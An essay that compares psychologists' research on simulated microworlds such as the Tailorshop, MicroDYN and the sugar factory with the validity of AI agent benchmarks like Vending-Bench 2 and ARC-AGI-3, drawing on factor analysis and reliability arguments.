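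Süß and Kretzschmar show how an overall intelligence score can dilute the correlation between reasoning and performance. Their data come from 137 Berlin high-school students who each ran two different Tailorshop companies in 1990. The students' combined result correlated at 0.34 with reasoning, 0.22 with creativity, 0.08 with speed and −0.03 with memory. It correlated at only 0.22 with their overall intelligence score, which mixes all four. The best narrow predictor was numerical reasoning, at 0.36, or 0.43 after correction for unreliability.

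This explanation fits Lohhausen less well, because Raven's and Cattell's tests measure reasoning rather than a broad mixture of abilities. However, both tests use abstract shapes, and in Berlin, tasks with shapes predicted Tailorshop results less well than tasks with numbers did. Testing with shapes could therefore have weakened the correlation between test scores and performance in Lohhausen, but noise and the narrow range of participants seem more likely causes.

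### What later studies found

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, pooled 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between complex problem solving and intelligence, so the zero correlation from Lohhausen is not typical. According to Süß and Kretzschmar, the figure was 0.34 for realistic simulations like the Tailorshop and 0.58 for tests built from many small systems. The correlation did not differ significantly between kinds of intelligence test, which counts against the breadth of the intelligence test as a general explanation for the low early results. Noise has more support as an explanation, since *The Impact of Symmetry* also attributes those results to design flaws and the poor reliability of the first simulations.

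The link can look much stronger when researchers correlate latent variables, which are abilities estimated from several scores with measurement error set aside. Funke and colleagues cite two studies in which Tailorshop performance and reasoning had latent correlations of 0.76 and 0.86, meaning they shared 58 and 74 per cent of their variation. The figure was 0.24, or 6 per cent shared variation, in the 2015 study by Greiff and colleagues that Funke and colleagues criticise.

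Funke and colleagues suspect that the low figure comes from treating the months of one game as separate measurements, which makes a lucky start look like ability. Luck is unrelated to reasoning, so this apparent ability correlates less with reasoning than real ability would. Inflated reliability can therefore make a simulation seem more independent of intelligence than it is.

The opposite error is also possible, because the corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability used to calculate it. With the intelligence test from the example above, an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.60 if the simulation's reliability is 0.4, but 0.85 if it is 0.2. Saying that reasoning matters a good deal in the Tailorshop therefore seems safer than picking a number between the 0.43 from Berlin and the 0.86.

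Knowledge matters at least as much as intelligence. Before the Berlin students took over their companies, they answered questions about economics and, after a short introduction, about the Tailorshop. Knowledge of the Tailorshop correlated with later success at 0.51, higher than any of the intelligence scales, and knowledge of economics at 0.36. When Süß and Kretzschmar included both in their statistical model, reasoning no longer had a significant direct effect. Good reasoners apparently did better because they already knew more about business, or because they learned more from the introduction.

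In a second experiment, 152 university students worked with a simulated forestry company whose trees and pests had abstract names. General knowledge of forestry correlated only weakly with performance (0.16, not significant). The realistic story that makes the Tailorshop attractive therefore also makes it partly a test of prior knowledge.

If complex problem solving were a single ability, people's scores on different microworlds should correlate strongly. Süß and Kretzschmar describe a study in which university students worked with the Tailorshop, a simulated power plant and a third system called *Learn!*. Scores on the three systems correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38, although each simulation was reliable enough to allow considerably higher correlations. Danner and colleagues reported a similar correlation of 0.31 between the Tailorshop and a spaceship simulation. In the three-system study,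 an intelligence test accounted for almost everything the scores had in common, which leaves very little for a separate problem-solving ability to explain. Apart from luck, a high score in one microworld seems to reflect reasoning, knowledge of the subject, and skill specific to that simulation.

### Looking for common abilities in AI benchmark scores

If the same is true of agents, sandbox scores should rise with a model's general ability. Two sandboxes with the same label, such as "planning" or "long-horizon coherence", may still rank models differently after controlling for that ability. To test this, researchers need to separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each.

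One approach comes from psychology. Researchers start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and assume that every score has the form

*score = α + λ × ability + error*

Each benchmark has its own α, which reflects how easy it is, and its own λ, or loading, which describes how strongly its scores depend on the ability. If all scores are on a standard scale, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. When a group of benchmarks correlates more strongly than their loadings predict, the researchers add a second ability, or factor, for that group. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

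Computer scientists have used scaling laws to predict a model's performance from its size (the number of adjustable values it contains), the amount of training data and the amount of computation. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues introduced a version that does not need the size. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Ruan and colleagues treat the first few sums as estimates of ability and use them to predict performance on new tasks.

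Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that both approaches largely rediscover size. Larger models do better on most things, so the dominant factor ends up as a stand-in for how large a model is. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 across many models, and that each correlates at 0.85 with size. With size removed, the partial correlation is

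*(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.*

Benchmarks that seemed to measure nearly the same thing would then have only 8 per cent of their remaining variation in common.

Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where a language model's size affects its abilities, and those abilities plus measurement error produce its scores. He fitted it to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. It described the data better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks he had left out more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Benchmark scores therefore seem to carry information about abilities beyond size, but correlation alone is weak evidence that benchmarks measure the same ability.

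### Whether sandboxes with the same label agree

Kearns's analysis covers only language tasks that a model answers directly, so it doesn't show whether tasks where an agent takes many steps in a sandbox share a factor with question-answering tests. They very likely share something, because the same model produces both the answers and the actions. But an agent's score also depends on its harness and on how well it recovers from its own mistakes, so agent tasks could also have a factor of their own. Finding out would require scores from the same models on both kinds of test, with the harness held constant.

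Hardy and colleagues got a more reliable ranking of models by spreading tasks over nine benchmarks, which indirectly suggests that rankings depend partly on the benchmark. However, the nine cover different kinds of work, so the result doesn't show whether two sandboxes meant to measure the same ability would also rank models differently.

The human findings give a reason to expect scores on agent benchmarks to disagree too. Suppose a second benchmark also aimed to test long-term coherence, as Vending-Bench 2 does, but had the agent maintain a large piece of software. Both would require the agent to keep track of old commitments, but Vending-Bench 2 also rewards haggling, while the second would reward programming. Whatever the agent's training happened to cover corresponds to the Berlin students' knowledge of the company.

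Noise makes this hard to check among the leading models. Without GPT-6 Astra, the estimated reliability of a five-run average among the rest of the top ten on Vending-Bench 2 was 0.12 or 0.82, depending on what the published ± figures mean. Suppose that a second sandbox has a reliability of 0.8 and measures exactly the same ability. The two sets of scores would still correlate at only √(0.12 × 0.8), or 0.31, if the lower estimate is right, and at 0.81 if the higher one is. A low correlation could therefore mean that the sandboxes measure different things, or merely that the models are too close together to tell apart reliably. With only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is also compatible with a true one between about −0.2 and 0.86.

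Testers could include weaker models to widen the spread of scores, but differences in general ability would then dominate the correlations. Even sandboxes with little else in common would appear to agree, so testers would need partial correlations like the one above. The prediction that tests with the same label need not agree is well supported for people but still open for agents. For now, a shared label is no reason to treat one sandbox as a substitute for another.

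### The dispute over using psychologists' methods on AI

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Psychologists check the factors behind a test on a sample of the people it is meant for. AI models don't belong to that population, so the factor loadings may be different for them, or the factors may not exist at all.

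Scores must satisfy measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues illustrate the danger of violating this condition with a personality questionnaire that averages 12 answers per trait on a scale from 1 to 5. It reverses the scoring for statements such as "I am quiet" to balance statements such as "I am outgoing", so a model that gives the same answer to every statement scores 3 on each trait. Human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so this model would look much like an ordinary person.

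Invariance can also fail between AI models. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score considerably by training it on legal questions, without making it more generally intelligent.

A further difficulty is that factors describe differences within a population, and it is unclear what the population of AI models is. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few base models. Suppose, for illustration, that they form 50 families of 90 models each, and that scores within a family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average score, they are then worth only

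*4,500 / (1 + 89 × 0.8) ≈ 62*

independent models. Sühr and colleagues add that a correlation between benchmarks may reflect nothing more than the amount of computation that went into training. If so, a new "intelligence" benchmark that agrees with the old ones hasn't shown that any of them measures intelligence.

They want researchers to develop tests around traits that distinguish AI models from one another, whether or not people have those traits. Such tests could use experiments that are impossible with people. For example, a researcher can ask the same model a question again with the answers in a different order, or train all models on the same practice material before comparing them.

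Defenders of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, accept part of this. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving human tests to AI. They note that fast thinking goes with high intelligence in people, whereas small models typically run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. But they want to keep the psychometric method. Researchers would use expert judgement or factor analysis to identify candidate abilities, which need not be human-like, then write tasks for each ability and check that the scores are reliable and have predictive value. Their main argument is that nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task it will meet, so evaluators need to measure broader abilities to predict how it will perform on the others.

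Sühr and colleagues recommend factor analysis for this too, so the two groups are closer than the title of their paper suggests. The remaining dispute is about where to start. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes starting from theories of human ability. A nomological network describes how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. In the human network, for instance, reasoning covers tasks like continuing a number sequence and correlates with working memory. Freiesleben argues that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a developer means by it, so a test that uses the word should begin from that sense. The network for AI may turn out to be different, and researchers don't have to assume that reasoning exists as a component inside the model. He also sees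 a practical advantage, since running one AI model on many tasks is much easier than testing the same people on all of them.

This is a good answer to the worry that the factors found in humans may not exist in AI, because researchers can revise the network when the data don't fit. It helps less with the shortage of independent models, since giving each model more tasks does not add models. Kearns's correction for size removes one thing models have in common, but not their shared training data or base models. A stricter check would be to leave out every model from one developer, estimate the factors from the rest, and see whether those factors predict how the omitted models perform in a sandbox.

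## Tests built from many small systems, and the dispute over what they measure

A game of the Tailorshop gives only one independent measurement, and players who start a second game have already learned from the first. To get around this, psychologists in Heidelberg developed MicroDYN around 2009, a test that replaced the one large simulation with eight to ten tiny ones. Each had its own rules, so that a bad start in one would not spoil the others. Funke, who had helped to develop the test, and two colleagues later argued that its consistency came from repeating nearly the same question.

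### How MicroDYN works

Each MicroDYN system has two or three inputs, which a person sets with sliders, and about as many outputs, which respond according to simple linear equations. Each system comes with a short story. In one, the person coaches a handball team, and three kinds of training affect the players' motivation, exhaustion and throwing power. The program labels the kinds of training only A, B and C, so knowing about handball doesn't help.

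The person first has about three minutes to try out the sliders, without any target, and draws lines on a diagram to show which inputs affect which outputs. The program then shows the correct diagram, and the person has two minutes and four steps to bring the outputs to given values.

A system with two inputs and two outputs might look like this:

*next X = X + a × A + b × B*

*next Y = Y + c × A + d × B*

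The person doesn't know the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Suppose X and Y both start at 10, and the person sets A and B to 1 at the same time. X rises to 11 and Y to 12. The person can conclude only that *a + b* = 1 and *c + d* = 2, and infinitely many values of the four numbers fit.

Varying one thing at a time, the exploration strategy of changing a single input while holding the others fixed, solves the system in two steps. With A at 1 and B at 0, X rises from 10 to 12 and Y stays at 10, so *a* is 2 and *c* is 0. With A at 0 and B at 1, X falls from 12 to 11 and Y rises from 10 to 12, so *b* is −1 and *d* is 2. The equations are therefore:

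*next X = X + 2A − B*

*next Y = Y + 2B*

Now suppose both outputs are back at 10 and the targets are 16 for X and 14 for Y. Y has to rise by 4, so the settings of B must add up to 2. Those settings will lower X by 2, so the settings of A must add up to 4. Setting A to 2 and B to 1 in each of two steps reaches both targets and leaves two steps unused.

Some systems are harder because an output changes by itself or affects another output. Suppose Y is 9 and grows by a third at every step. Someone who changes only A will see Y rise to 12 and may wrongly draw a line from A to Y. The simplest way to catch this mistake is to leave every input at zero for a step and see whether Y still rises.

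Two related tests use the same format of many short tasks. The Genetics Lab uses similar equations with a story about genes. MicroFIN uses finite state automata, systems with a fixed set of states in which each action leads from one state to another, like the menus of a mobile phone. MicroDYN tasks also appeared in PISA 2012, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. COMPRO, a commercial test based on these tasks, followed in 2015.

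### What MicroDYN scores have to do with reasoning and grades

In *Complex problem solving — More than reasoning?*, Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2012) gave eight MicroDYN systems to 222 university students. Up to a week later, the students took Raven's matrices as a test of reasoning and reported their school grades. For each system, the researchers recorded whether the student had varied each input on its own at least once (strategy), whether the diagram was completely correct (knowledge), and whether all outputs had reached their targets (control).

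The researchers found two separate abilities, knowledge and control, rather than the three they expected. The latent variable for the third, strategy, correlated at 0.97 with the one for knowledge, which made the two practically indistinguishable, so the researchers dropped strategy from the rest of the analysis. Scores were fairly consistent across the eight systems, with an internal consistency of 0.73 for knowledge and 0.79 for control.

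Reasoning accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in knowledge and 31 per cent of the variation in control. But reasoning had no significant direct effect on control once the model included knowledge. This is a little surprising, because everyone had seen the correct diagram by the time they controlled the systems. Wüstenberg and colleagues conclude that better reasoners controlled the systems better because they had learned more while exploring them. The Berlin students who ran the Tailorshop showed much the same pattern.

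Reasoning explained about 12 per cent of the variation in school grades, and adding MicroDYN raised this to 18 per cent. The entire gain came from the knowledge score, and the control score, which measures something closer to what a Tailorshop player does, added nothing. That may only be because schools rarely ask pupils to control a system, and the researchers suggest checking the control score against a measure such as how well factory workers handle machines.

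A correlation of 0.97 makes it look as if knowing the strategy were almost the whole test. The results for individual systems complicate this:

| System | Varied one thing at a time | Drew the correct diagram | Reached the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (average) | 82% | 85% | 62% |
| 6 | 89% | 21% | 47% |
| 7 | 90% | 29% | 52% |
| 8 | 90% | 7% | 70% |

In the last three systems, outputs change by themselves or affect one another. About nine students in ten used the strategy on these systems, and most still got the diagram wrong. The correlation can still be high because it depends on how students rank, not on how many succeed. Students who did not use the strategy almost never drew a correct diagram (3.4 per cent of the time, excluding the very easy first system), so they ranked near the bottom on both measures. The strategy therefore seems close to necessary for drawing a correct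 diagram, but it isn't sufficient.

### The exchange of 2015 to 2017

In *Sometimes less is more* (2015), Samuel Greiff and four colleagues compared the small systems with the Tailorshop. Their participants, 339 German university students, played one game of the Tailorshop and worked on tasks from MicroDYN, the Genetics Lab and MicroFIN. Funke and colleagues counted 28 small tasks. *Sometimes More is Too Much*, a reply by Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017), corrected this to 24: 10 from MicroDYN, 12 from the Genetics Lab and 2 from MicroFIN.

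In the 2015 study, the latent correlations among the three small-system tests were 0.62 to 0.73, while their correlations with the Tailorshop were only 0.25 to 0.43. The researchers took this as evidence that the small tests are the more valid measure of complex problem solving. The results on school grades were less clear. After the researchers controlled for reasoning, science grades correlated at 0.13 with MicroDYN and 0.12 with the Tailorshop, neither significant. MicroFIN had the highest correlation, 0.22, although it had only two tasks.

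Funke and colleagues object that the argument from the correlations is circular. If a teacher gives a class three mental arithmetic tests and one essay, scores on the arithmetic tests will correlate more strongly with one another than with the essay scores, but that doesn't make the arithmetic tests better measures of academic ability.

Greiff and colleagues answer that the result could have gone against them, since all four tests might have correlated equally. They also ran a second analysis with fewer statistical assumptions, which took the ratio of correlations between tasks from different tests to correlations between tasks from the same test. The ratios were 0.60 to 0.76 among the small tests and 0.24 to 0.45 between those tests and the Tailorshop, and controlling for reasoning changed them little. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of test measure partly different things. But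 the correlations can't show which kind measures complex problem solving. Testing that would require an outcome that doesn't come from any of the tests.

The critics also call the comparison lopsided, because a single game had to stand for all the older microworlds and compete with many separate tasks. Greiff and colleagues accept that using only one microworld was a limitation. They say that the others no longer run on current computers, and that repeated Tailorshop games would take an hour or more each and would let players learn from one game to the next. If so, the difficulty of getting a second measurement is a real drawback of the Tailorshop and not something the comparison did to it. It is a drawback in reliability, though, and the 2015 study drew its conclusion about validity. (To the complaint about dependent months, Greiff and colleagues replied that they had followed scoring advice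 that two of the critics had co-written.)

The most important objection is that the small systems are too similar. Psychologists use the term *bloated specific* for a factor that appears only because the items of a test are very similar. Such a test has high reliability but covers little of the ability it is named after. Funke and colleagues think MicroDYN may be such a test. They argue that nothing in it happens at random, so varying one thing at a time solves practically every system. The test may then measure a mixture of intelligence and scientific reasoning, which would explain why it predicts science grades. They doubt that this is enough for a business consultant, the 2015 study's example of a complex problem solver, because consultants can't restructure a company by changing one thing at a time. They add that people could easily train for a test that rests on a single strategy, which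 matters if schools or employers use it to select applicants.

Greiff and colleagues reply that every test built by clear rules has similar items. Matrix tests such as Raven's also repeat one format, yet psychologists rank them among their best tests. Greiff and colleagues also cite a study in which six construction rules fully determined how difficult a MicroDYN system was.

The table above counts against the strongest version of the objection. If varying one thing at a time were enough, students would not have failed on systems 6 to 8. But they may have lacked little more than the habit of checking what happens when they do nothing, which would be easy to teach. In that case, MicroDYN would measure two techniques, far fewer than running a simulated company or town requires.

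The comparison with matrices supports Greiff and colleagues' case less than it seems to. Similar items do not make a test bad, but psychologists trust matrix tests because the scores predict performance on many tasks that look nothing like matrices. In 2017, MicroDYN had little evidence of this kind apart from school grades. Having rules that determine item difficulty doesn't strengthen the case either, because a very narrow test can have them too.

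Greiff and colleagues make a better point: if reasoning is part of complex problem solving, controlling for it reduces a good test's predictive power more than a bad one's. That explains why the small tests' advantage in predicting grades shrank. It also means that an ordinary reasoning test could have provided much of the same predictive power.

Both sides have some stake in the dispute. Greiff receives royalties from COMPRO, and the critics helped develop both the Tailorshop and the small systems. The evidence they exchanged suggests that MicroDYN measures something consistently and is useful for studying how people explore, but that it covers less than the name "complex problem solving" implies. The critics recommend a varied set of fairly complex tasks.

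### Ten similar tasks or ten different ones

If the critics are right about MicroDYN, an AI benchmark made of many similar tasks could look reliable and still measure mainly one technique. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that the variance of agents' scores on a task has three sources: 0.1 comes from a broad ability to explore and control systems, 0.3 from mastery of a particular technique, and 0.6 from chance and the quirks of the task. If ten tasks all need the same technique, the variance of the average score is

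*0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6/10 = 0.46.*

The broad ability and the technique both count as stable differences between agents, so the test has a reliability of 0.4/0.46, or 0.87. But the broad ability contributes only 0.1/0.46, or 22 per cent, of the variance. As more tasks are added, reliability approaches 1, while the broad ability's share never exceeds 25 per cent.

If each of the ten tasks needs a different technique, the variance is

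*0.1 + 0.3/10 + 0.6/10 = 0.19.*

A developer who checks how well scores on the tasks correlate will now find a reliability of only 0.53. But the broad ability's share has risen to 53 per cent, so the test measures that ability much better despite its lower reliability. Developers who discard tasks that correlate poorly with the rest may therefore be narrowing their benchmark.

The agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed fit this pattern, because varied tasks improved the ranking of models far more than extra tasks of the same kind. But their analysis doesn't show whether the tasks within a benchmark share a technique, so it helps to look at what agents do when they have to discover the rules of a system.

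### How language models explore

In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a task much like MicroDYN. Each of 174 problems hides a formula that combines three to five variables by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The model chooses values for the variables, receives the result, and tries to work out the formula.

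Without guidance, the models rarely explored systematically. In the closely examined runs that had no worked examples, only 21.63 per cent of exploratory steps changed exactly one variable. When the researchers guided the models through a cycle of exploring, reasoning and proposing a formula, and told them to change one variable at a time, the share rose to 91.64 per cent.

Success rose much less. Without worked examples, Llama-3.3-70B found 12.6 per cent of the formulas unguided and 24.7 per cent with guidance, and GPT-4o went from 16.1 to 19.5 per cent. These gains may not come from the strategy, because models in the guided version also received feedback on whether a proposed formula was correct.

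Another experiment by Knežević and colleagues isolates the strategy better. The researchers collected the observations themselves, varying one thing at a time, and gave them to the models. They compared the results with those of models that had chosen their own steps. They did this for seven models, each with zero, one or three worked examples, which makes 21 comparisons. With the researchers' observations, success rose in eight comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in five. The researchers describe the improvement as consistent for five of the models, but their own figures don't support this.

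Multiplication and division probably explain part of this. In a linear system, A has the same effect whatever B is. If the hidden formula is A × B, raising A by 1 adds 3 to the result when B is 3, and 5 when B is 5. Varying one thing at a time still produces clean observations, but the model also needs the separate skill of working out how the effects combine. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so their low success rates are out of date. The result is still a reason not to assume that an agent that scores well on strategy will succeed.

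Labels also affected performance. On 26 formulas from science, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time when the variables were called A, B and C without explanation. Given the usual abbreviations and full names, it found all 26. This supports MicroDYN's use of uninformative labels. It also means that an agent benchmark with realistic names may partly test prior knowledge, as the Tailorshop does with people.

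*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) also found that more exploration need not mean more success. It tested eight models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, on three business tasks of up to 100 rounds each. In the procurement task, an agent buys equipment on a fixed budget without knowing how effective each product is. Newer reasoning models tried a larger share of distinct purchase plans than older ones, but this share had no clear relationship with their scores. This is only indirect evidence about varying one thing at a time, since an agent can try many different plans without doing that. The reasoning models did better than the others mainly because they were good at the calculations needed to fit purchases into the budget.

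In the scheduling task, an agent assigns workers to jobs. After each attempt, it learns about some pairs that would rather be matched with each other. On the hardest version, models that kept running into problems that had already been reported to them scored much lower. How well a model used its observations seems to have mattered more than how many different things it tried.

The pricing task resembles the harder MicroDYN systems because the market changes regardless of what the agent does. On the easiest version of the task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated these changes in 10 of 12 markets. GPT-5, the second-best model on that version, adapted far less well.

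All three tasks require learning from trial and error, but the models' ranking was not the same across them. OpenAI's o4-mini came third in procurement, fifth in scheduling and sixth in pricing. A benchmark of a hundred procurement tasks could have placed it third very reliably and still have been a poor guide to its performance in scheduling and pricing.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The best-known current test of interactive rule discovery is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to find out what the cells represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

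People can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. An agent gets 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than people needed.

When the test launched, the best model scored 0.51 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for December, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

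| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

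People remember why they made their last move. The adapter gives a model a similar memory, so its scores are probably fairer to compare with the human baseline. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other because it treats them all alike, but its scores partly reflect how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning.

There is some evidence that a single approach solves most of the games. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent without Schema and 95.35 per cent with it. Some of the gain came from rerunning: if a game scored below 80, they ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing something similar to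 Schema's approach without the harness. It turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them.

Memory also makes a large difference. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Frieder's system runs an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. He credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. Yet several of those choices served to fit a large model onto limited hardware. In the games, his agents test hypotheses with short series of actions and record which rules they have confirmed or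 ruled out, which is similar to what Schema does. Carrying out one general approach may take many pieces of engineering.

Writing down a theory, testing it and planning with it is a much broader approach than varying one thing at a time. It would help in many situations outside the games, so ARC-AGI-3 does not look narrow in the way that MicroDYN does. But unlike in a business, nothing in any of the games changes while the agent thinks, and no supplier tries to cheat it.

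The ARC-AGI-3 scores also only partly match those from Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Astra was first on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September, as one would expect if both tests measured the same ability. But GPT-5.6 Sol was fourth out of more than 60 models, despite scoring only 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness. The two tests used different harnesses, so the mismatch could be another effect of memory. Running the same models in Vending-Bench 2 with and without a harness like Schema would be a better check. If writing and testing a theory of the customers and suppliers also raised profits there, ARC-AGI-3 would have the kind of outside evidence that MicroDYN lacked in 2017.

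## Experiments on people that change how the simulation behaves

The Tailorshop and MicroDYN differ in story, scoring, number of variables and duration, so researchers can't tell from a weak correlation between scores on the two which difference matters. They can find out by changing only one property of a simulation, such as the delay between a decision and its effect.

A change of this kind may only make the task harder. Suppose three players score 60, 50 and 40 without a delay, and 40, 30 and 20 with one. They rank in the same order, so both versions may well measure the same ability. But if they score 30, 45 and 35 with the delay, the best player has become the worst, and a high score means something different in each version. This change in ranking would threaten the validity of the score, whereas a lower average alone would not.

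To detect such a shift, researchers have to give both versions to the same people, or check whether scores on the two versions correlate equally strongly with something else, such as intelligence. Few of the microworld experiments did either, so most show only that a property affects the average score.

### The sugar factory

One of the simplest simulations in this field has a single control and a single result. In Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, people learned to run systems such as a sugar factory, where the player sets the number of workers and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The rule is:

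*output = 2 × workers − previous output*

The simulation measures the workforce in hundreds of workers and output in thousands of tons, and it keeps both values between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of trials, it also randomly raises or lowers output by 1,000 tons. The player has to keep output at 9,000 tons, although 8,000 and 10,000 also count as on target.

A sensible-looking rule is to hire 100 workers for every 1,000 tons that are missing, and to dismiss workers at the same rate when there is too much sugar. If the factory starts with 600 workers and 6,000 tons, this is what happens without the random element:

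| Trial | Workers | Calculation (thousands of tons) | Output in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 12 − 12 = 0, below the minimum | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,200 (the maximum) | 24 − 1 = 23, above the maximum | 12,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 18 − 12 = 6 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 24 − 6 = 18, above the maximum | 12,000 |
| 6 | 900 | 18 − 12 = 6 | 6,000 |

High output on one trial lowers output on the next, so keeping the workforce constant may never bring output to the target. A workforce of 900 would hold output at 9,000 tons if it were already there, but if a player starts at 6,000 tons and keeps 900 workers, output alternates between 12,000 and 6,000 tons and never hits the target.

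The player can stay close to the target by choosing a workforce halfway between the target and the last output. After 6,000 tons this is 750 workers, so the player can choose 700 or 800 and get 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Someone who always did this would be on target in about five trials out of six, despite the random element. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995), the 38 students who played a close copy of the game were on target in about 8 of the first 30 trials and 9 of the next 30.

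Berry and Broadbent studied how well people control a system and how this relates to what they can say about it. In three experiments, they varied practice and instruction, then gave participants a written questionnaire. Practice improved participants' control but not their questionnaire answers, while verbal instruction did the reverse. Instruction improved control only when people also talked through what they were doing, and talking alone had no effect.

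### Why good players gave poor answers

Nine of the ten correlations Berry and Broadbent calculated between control and correct answers were negative, although only one of these was significant by itself. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people have two ways of learning. One is selective and effortful and produces knowledge they can report. In the other, they passively pick up what tends to go together.

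Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces make 144 combinations, and most of the questions asked what would follow from one of them. A player who keeps missing the target sees many more of these combinations than one who finds it early and stays near it, and so has a better chance of knowing the answers.

The results from their 38 students gave some support to this. In the second block of trials, the number of different combinations a student had seen correlated at −0.40 with control and at 0.37 with correct answers. Students answered 56 per cent of questions correctly when they had seen the combination before, and 39 per cent when they had not. But the correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which is not significant.

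The explanation should not apply to people who have learned almost nothing, who will do badly on both measures, or to people who have worked out the rule, who will do well on both. Buchner and colleagues used a statistical model to separate out ten such students, and among the other 28 the correlation between control and answers was −0.73. The selection partly produced this figure, because the model sorted students by the same two scores. The model did not use the number of combinations, which still correlated at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers among these 28.

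Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, also finds little evidence for a strong separation between the two kinds of knowledge, and concludes that people have conscious access to what they learn in the sugar factory. The theory of two learning systems is therefore doubtful, at least for this task. It is safer to conclude that training can improve control without improving people's answers, or the reverse, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

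### Delays in fighting forest fires

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with a simulated forest fire that keeps spreading while the player thinks. The player acts as fire chief, sees a map, receives reports from a spotter plane and sends out fire-fighting units.

Brehmer first compared delay with complexity, which he varied through the number and efficiency of the units. According to Funke, complexity had little or no effect as long as the units' total efficiency stayed the same. But even a minimal delay in feedback was disastrous. Brehmer concluded that players had not formed a model that let them predict the fire, and only reacted to what they saw.

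Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay:

- Dead time is the interval before the system starts to respond to a decision.
- A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect, for example while the units drive to the fire and put it out.
- An information delay is the interval before the player learns about the effect.

Players seemed to cope with time constants, which they could watch on the screen, but not with dead time or late reports, which they had to infer. To compensate for the driving time, a player has to send enough units to fight the fire as it will be when they arrive.

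Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, tested whether players make this estimate. Ten students each fought 28 fires with eight units on a map of 324 squares. Some fires were so close to the base that one unit was enough, and others were so far away that they needed four. The students sent about 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost one square on average to the close fires, as expected, but 5.7 to the distant ones, where correct play from the base would have lost four.

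The students also worked around the problem by moving nearly all their units away from the base and spreading them over the map before a fire broke out. In another experiment, 40 students could not move their units until a fire started. They did worse and, unlike the other students, did not adjust the number of units they sent to the number each fire needed. The two experiments also differed in speed and in whether the screen showed costs, so the ban on early moves may not fully explain the different results.

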